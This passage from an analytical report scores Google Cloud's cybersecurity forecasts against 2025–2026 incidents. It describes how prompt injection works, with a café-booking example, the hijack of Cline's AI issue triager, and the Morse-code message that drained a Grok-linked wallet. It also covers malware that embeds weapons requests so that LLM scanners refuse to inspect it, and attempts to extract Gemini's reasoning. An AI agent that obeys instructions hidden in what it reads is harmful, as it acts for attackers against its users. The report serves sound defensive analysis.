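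Performing most of the tasks in an attack doesn't mean an agent did most of the difficult work or bore most of the responsibility, because it can make thousands of routine requests while a person makes the key decision, such as which ministry to attack. Still, Anthropic's case shows that agents were already carrying out most of the steps of an espionage campaign before Google Cloud forecast that attackers would adopt them.

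Anthropic did not publish its account until 13 November 2025, nine days after the forecast. But in August 2025 it had described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them, so agentic attacks were public knowledge when the 2026 edition appeared. Google Cloud deserves credit for expecting these attacks to spread, but not for foreseeing a new kind of attack.

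Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, documented another hacker, a Chinese speaker who used the DeepSeek model as an autonomous operator. The agent found targets, looked for suitable tools and started attacks without human intervention. The hacker also exploited flaws by hand, and the confirmed impact came from this manual work. Launching an attack is much easier to automate than succeeding at one, so the case is a reason for caution about the more dramatic reports.

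Government agencies reported a broader increase in autumn 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Much like Matthews, John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, said that attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues".

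Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026) reported that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, more than seven times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count covers all unauthorised access, so it doesn't show how much of the rise AI caused. According to Newsweek, the FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

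These agencies don't share Google's commercial interest in the forecast, so their agreement is good evidence that the rise is more than marketing. But they may have relied partly on the same security companies' findings, so their conclusions may not be fully independent of one another.

### Are attackers exploiting flaws faster?

The attacks on PaperCut, which makes printer management software, show how short the delay can now be. Attackers were already exploiting two flaws in the software in late August 2026, before a fix existed. Riley reported that security researchers, including some at the company Huntress, used LLMs to produce working exploits within a day of disclosure. Three days later, a separate campaign began, hitting hundreds of organisations. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet attacks, believed the attackers had used LLMs to build their exploits. In one case, they gained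 control of a victim's whole network within minutes.

An increase in exploits doesn't always lead to more successful attacks. On 21 October, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, fixed two flaws. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but Otto reported that most of them didn't work and that AI had probably written them.

Google also counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, according to Otto, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The rise is consistent with AI helping attackers find flaws, but 22 is one month's figure, and the count doesn't separate flaws found with AI from the rest. Better detection could also raise the count.

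These figures cover individual flaws or counts of flaws, and most come from 2026, so none of them updates the five-day average in the 2025 edition. A fair test of the forecast needs a 2025 average calculated the same way as the earlier ones.

### Can anyone measure "the norm"?

Google Cloud didn't define "the norm". It could mean that most attackers use AI for something or that most attacks depend on it. In September, Hultquist told ITPro that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". If he's right, AI has become the norm in the first sense. But he called this an assumption, and "some capacity" could include minor uses such as translating an email.

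AI may have been the norm by such a loose standard before the forecast appeared, since the 2026 edition described attackers using it extensively for research and phishing in 2024. GTIG's reports contain only a small number of named cases that meet a strict standard, such as agents carrying out most of an intrusion. Mandiant judged that 2025 was not the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, which also shows that the use of AI in attacks can be much more common than attacks in which AI is decisive.

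Google can't tell from Gemini misuse what share of all attackers use AI, and some attackers now use AI where Google can't see it. ITPro reported that UNC6508, a group linked to China, ran an AI model inside cloud systems it had broken into, where the companies that sell access to models could not monitor its requests.

Google Cloud could have made the forecast measurable by reporting the share of Mandiant's investigations that found evidence of attackers using AI, and predicting the next year's share. This share would understate attackers' use of AI, which often leaves no trace, but a large change from one year to the next would still be informative.

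### The outlook for 2027

In its outlook for 2027, published on 11 November 2026, Google predicts fully autonomous attack frameworks and stealthier tools. Five days later, GTIG announced exploit_agent. The previous year, the report on AI-enabled malware had also come out shortly after the forecast, by one day. In both years, Google's forecasters probably knew about findings that their readers had not yet seen, so the later announcement is weak evidence of a successful prediction.

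The forecast of stealthier tools is riskier, because current tools are so noisy. It will also be harder to check. If attackers learn to hide their agents' activity, investigators will find fewer agents, so a year with few detections could mean the forecast was either right or wrong.

| Prediction | Verdict | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| 2025: attackers experiment more with AI for finding flaws, coding and studying targets | Borne out | GTIG found malware that consults LLMs as it runs, though "more evidence" of experiments set a low bar |
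| 2025: demand grows for models without safety restrictions | Partly borne out | Criminals sold such services, but this is only indirect evidence of demand |
| 2025: time-to-exploit holds or shortens | No verdict | Fast individual cases from 2026 can't replace an average for 2025 |
| 2025: companies increasingly struggle | Not shown | The clearest signs of strain came in autumn 2026 |
| 2026: AI use moves from the exception to the norm | Partly borne out | Use grew and became more advanced, but nobody has measured how common it is |
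| 2026: attackers adopt agentic systems to automate steps of an attack | Borne out | Google found agents in several live intrusions, and Unit 42 documented another case, but the practice predated the forecast |

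## Attacks on organisations' own AI systems, and AI in defence

Organisations that adopt AI give attackers a new target. An AI agent may hold passwords, read confidential files and run commands, so anyone who can steer the agent may be able to do the same. The 2026 edition made several predictions about this risk, and both editions predicted how defenders would use AI.

### The 2026 predictions

The most prominent prediction is about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI system reads. Google Cloud called it "a present danger" and expected "a significant rise in these attacks throughout 2026". It said attackers would move from proofs of concept to "large-scale data exfiltration and sabotage campaigns". Another sentence on the same page, beginning "We may also begin to see", predicts only more discussion of prompt injection and direct attacks on AI models,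 so the stronger prediction is the one worth testing.

Google Cloud also predicted that employees would use "shadow agents", AI agents that their organisation has not approved, creating "invisible, uncontrolled pipelines for sensitive data". It expected organisations to start treating agents as "distinct digital actors". Each agent would have its own managed identity, much like an employee's account, with permissions that cover one task and then expire.

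### How prompt injection works

Suppose a customer asks an AI agent to read a café's website and book a table for two, but the owner has added a line to the page telling AI systems to book for six. The LLM inside the agent receives the request and the page as one stream of text and has no fully reliable way to distinguish the customer's instructions from the café's, so it may book for six. A chatbot that could not make bookings would at worst give a wrong answer.

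The more an AI agent can do, the more harm an attack on it can cause. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes assistants that edit files, run commands and use the internet on a programmer's behalf, while relying on unvetted outside material. Hidden instructions in that material can make an assistant run commands for the attacker.

Google uses several layers of defence, so that one can catch what another misses. It hardens the model against manipulation and uses separate classifiers to filter malicious instructions out of outside text. It also adds reminders to keep the model focused on what the user wanted. Other software cleans the model's output, and the agent has to ask the user before it takes a high-risk action. In the café example, the customer would see "table for six" and could correct it. This check depends on a person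 being there and paying attention, which companies often use agents to avoid.

### Prompt injection in 2026

The best-documented attack of the year hit Cline, a popular AI coding tool. Cline's developers used an AI model to sort problem reports filed on GitHub, a code-sharing site. According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, any GitHub user could trigger the model by filing a report, and the model was allowed to run commands and edit files. An attacker hid instructions in a report and eventually obtained the credential for publishing new versions of Cline. On 17 February, a tampered version was available for about eight hours.

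LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) takes its headline from a blog post that counted about 4,000 downloads. Fewer machines may have been affected, since one machine can download a program more than once. The tampered version installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, without the user's consent. Willison (2026) was relieved that it did nothing worse, and criticised Cline for not acting promptly on a researcher's warning about the flaw.

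The investigation *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* found that the attacker had come across the researcher's demonstration and used it before the researcher announced it. Google Cloud had predicted this step from proof of concept to real attack, but the attacker doesn't seem to have stolen or sabotaged much.

OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) describes a second case, from May, in which someone used a message in Morse code to trick Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, and Bankrbot, an agent that handles cryptocurrency, into transferring tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000. Bankr, the company behind the wallet, said about 80% of the funds had come back, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. That leaves a loss of $30,000 to $40,000, which is small for cybercrime. The wallet was also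 an odd target, because Bankr's founder said that nobody at Grok's developer, xAI, administered it.

Mandiant has found further weaknesses by attacking clients' systems with their permission. *Why Securing the Prompt is Only the Beginning of AI Application Security* (matthewnichols, 2026), a post on Google's community forum, describes a test of a bank's chatbot before its launch, in which the testers inserted fake system messages into the chat history. Tests like this show that a system is vulnerable, but they can't show how often criminals exploit such weaknesses. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* report of September 2026 covers both tests and real incidents, and most of the incidents involve a different route into AI systems.

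### TeamPCP and poisoned software

Programmers usually build software partly from ready-made packages, known as dependencies, which they install from public collections such as PyPI and npm. Anyone who tampers with a popular package can reach everyone who installs it. Security researchers call this a supply chain attack.

In late March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP, which Google tracks as UNC6780, claimed responsibility for several of these attacks. Google Cloud reported that the affected projects included Trivy, a tool that scans software for flaws, and LiteLLM, which lets an application use models from several AI companies. The group planted SANDCLOCK, a program that stole cloud keys and GitHub credentials from the systems victims used to build software. It then made money from the credentials by partnering with ransomware and extortion groups. Mandiant responded to "numerous" incidents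 linked to the campaign.

LiteLLM is the victim most relevant to the forecast, because organisations that use it give it their keys to AI services. GTIG warned that attackers with access to an organisation's AI could use its models to find and collect confidential information, but didn't report a case of this.

TeamPCP soon paid more attention to AI tools. From April it used a new credential stealer, DUSTMAKER. SiliconANGLE reported that DUSTMAKER could hide files in AI coding assistants' folders. The group also published tampered copies of software that connects AI models to other tools. GTIG told The Hacker News (*Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026) that SANDCLOCK had contained none of DUSTMAKER's techniques against AI.

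One of those techniques was an unusual use of prompt injection. Some of the group's malware contained extreme requests about weapons, probably so that an LLM-based security scanner would refuse to process the file and miss the malicious code in it. TeamPCP was apparently relying on the AI to follow its safety rules, whereas Google Cloud's forecast described prompt injection as a way to make AI bypass them.

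Mandiant's September report also describes an attack on a company that provides software over the internet. The attacker hijacked a programmer's session with an AI coding assistant, and the assistant recommended a package that the attacker had poisoned. Once the package was in place, the attacker stole credentials, spread a self-copying program called Shai-Hulud through about 100 of the company's internal code repositories, and took the source code of its products. The attacker then poisoned one of the company's own packages, which infected a second employee. Mandiant did not name the attacker. Townsend reported that TeamPCP developed Shai-Hulud, but the program is publicly available, so others could have used it.

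Townsend also attributed the six-hour credential theft by AI agents to TeamPCP, probably by mistake. SiliconANGLE, The Hacker News and Techzine covered the same GTIG report, and all three attributed the theft to an unnamed, financially motivated attacker and discussed TeamPCP separately. According to SiliconANGLE, the agents' traffic looked legitimate because it came from the network addresses of the organisation whose cloud systems the attacker had broken into.

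### Did the forecast stress the wrong route?

The attacks that did the most documented damage in 2026 came through dependencies. GTIG wrote in May that attackers had made no breakthrough in bypassing the security of the most advanced models and were instead using "traditional supply chain tactics". In February, researchers at VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, had found malicious add-ons for OpenClaw that posed as useful "skills". The March edition of the Mandiant report said that the most pressing problems were rarely new, "AI-specific" attacks.

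None of the 2026 edition's entries on AI mentions poisoned dependencies. This is a considerable omission, because a company that followed the forecast closely might have bought a prompt filter but still let its programmers install whatever their AI assistants suggested. The forecast was more accurate about the scale of theft than about how attackers would carry it out.

It's hard to say how much more common supply chain attacks were than prompt injection. The Cline attack counts as both, because it began with prompt injection and ended with a tampered package. Poisoned packages are also much easier to count, because they have version numbers and download figures, while a successful injection may leave only an odd sentence in a log that nobody reads. Prompt injection could therefore have been more common than the known cases suggest.

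### Copying and stealing models

Attackers can also target the models themselves. In February 2026, Google Cloud reported that attempts to copy its models had increased over the previous year. The attempts used distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to many questions. Developers often distil models legitimately, and Google Cloud sells tools for it, but distilling Gemini without permission breaks Google's terms of service.

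One campaign used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which Google normally shows users only in summary. The range of questions suggested that the attackers wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognised the attempt in real time and reduced the risk.

The copiers used ordinary access to the model and didn't break into anything, though Google calls these attempts "attacks". GTIG traced them to private companies and researchers around the world. It saw no direct attacks by state-backed hackers on the most advanced models in 2025, and acknowledged that distillation doesn't usually put ordinary users at risk. The main victim is the company whose model a competitor copies. The Hacker News reported that by September copiers were also targeting the ability of Google's models to understand and generate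 images and video.

Other criminals stole models by breaking in. SiliconANGLE reported that Mandiant had worked on several extortion cases involving stolen AI assets. The victims were technology, media and healthcare organisations, which lost their own models as well as prompts and source code. One group took drug research and a model from a healthcare organisation and threatened to publish both. These cases fit "direct targeting" better than distillation does, though a thief who copies everything on a server will take any models stored there, even if they weren't the target.

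### Shadow agents and agent identities

Surveys and usage data support the general worry about unapproved AI, but they contain little evidence about agents. Check Point's *AI Security* (2026) found that the average organisation runs ten AI applications a month, many without formal approval, and that high-risk prompts doubled in a year. Check Point sells security products, and its count covers all kinds of AI applications. An employee who pastes a contract into an unapproved chatbot may leak it, but this is the older "shadow AI" problem that Google Cloud expected agents to make worse.

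Rubrik Zero Labs' *The State of the Agent* (2026), which drew on a survey of 1,625 IT and security leaders worldwide, called agents the biggest expansion of what attackers can target in organisations since the move to cloud computing. Rubrik is also a security vendor. Its respondents can report how worried they are, but they can't count agents that employees haven't told them about. Network records or an anonymous survey of employees would be better evidence of how common those agents are.

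None of the well-documented 2026 leaks described here began with an employee's own unapproved agent. The Cline attack put unapproved agents on many programmers' computers, but an attacker installed them.

The prediction about agent identities has more support, at least in what vendors have launched. *Big Tech’s AI security launches preview the 2027 defense playbook* (Wong, 2026) lists verifiable identities for agents among the recent launches from Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and Google. These launches show that vendors expect demand, but not how many customers have given their agents separate identities, and Wong presented them as a preview of 2027.

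In September, Mandiant was still urging organisations to adopt "clearly identified, adaptive identity controls", which suggests that many had not. Some of the year's intrusions depended on the kind of long-lasting credential that Google Cloud wanted to replace. Mandiant traced one at a global healthcare organisation to a programmer's "long-lived" credential. In April, another attacker used an exposed GitHub token to run expensive AI chips at a victim's expense.

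### AI in defence

For 2025, Google Cloud expected "semi-autonomous" security operations, in which AI does part of the work and people stay in charge. For 2026, it went further and expected AI to have "fundamentally reshaped" the work of security analysts, who investigate alerts about possible intrusions. Instead of "drowning in alerts", analysts would direct AI agents. Each alert would come with an AI-written summary, and the analyst could approve a response "in minutes, not hours".

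The last claim could be tested if someone published response times from before and after the change, but Google Cloud gave no starting figure. Its best examples of defensive AI find and fix software flaws, which has little to do with handling an analyst's queue of alerts. GTIG's May report describes Big Sleep, an agent that helped find a flaw attackers were about to use, and CodeMender, an experimental agent that fixes flaws.

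Independent evidence on analysts' work is scarce. Wong's list of launches includes automated responses to threats, but this is again evidence only of what companies can buy. Zorz (2026), in *Google Cloud CISO talks agentic AI security*, interviewed Google Cloud's security chief, Chris Betz, on topics including the role of junior analysts. The interview's full title refers to "the future of the SOC" (the security operations centre, where analysts work), so the change in analysts' work was apparently still under way in late November.

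Mandiant's publications give little sign that defenders' work has become easier. Its September report said that round-the-clock automated defence was difficult when "operational capacity is already stretched thin". According to M-Trends, intruders also went unnoticed for longer in 2025, the year for which Google Cloud had forecast semi-autonomous operations. That is a weak test, because North Korean IT workers accounted for some of the increase and M-Trends doesn't separate organisations that use AI agents from those that don't. A fair test would compare similar security teams with and without agents, and measure missed attacks as well as time saved.

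Defensive agents can also become targets. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports on research into AI agents that review code for security problems. The researchers argued that if an agent decides on its own what is safe to run, an attacker only has to manipulate that decision. TeamPCP's attempt to deter LLM-based scanners exploits a similar dependence on the AI's judgement. This is a reason to be cautious about the speed the forecast promised, because an analyst who approves an AI-written summary within minutes has little time to notice that an attacker has manipulated the AI.

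### Verdicts

| Prediction | Verdict | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| 2026: prompt injection rises significantly | Partly borne out | Attackers used it in several real cases, but known losses were small and nobody has measured the rise |
| 2026: attacks on organisations' AI lead to large-scale theft and sabotage | Partly borne out | TeamPCP stole credentials on a large scale, but mainly through poisoned packages, and there is little evidence of sabotage |
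| 2026: direct targeting of models | Too vague to score | Google Cloud predicted only that researchers might discuss it more |
| 2026: shadow agents become a critical problem and leak data | Not shown | The available figures cover AI applications in general |
| 2026: agents receive managed identities | Partly borne out | Large vendors launched products, but adoption is unknown |
| 2025: security operations become semi-autonomous | Too vague to score | Almost any automation would qualify |
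| 2026: analysts direct AI agents and respond in minutes | Not shown | No independent figures on adoption or response times support it |
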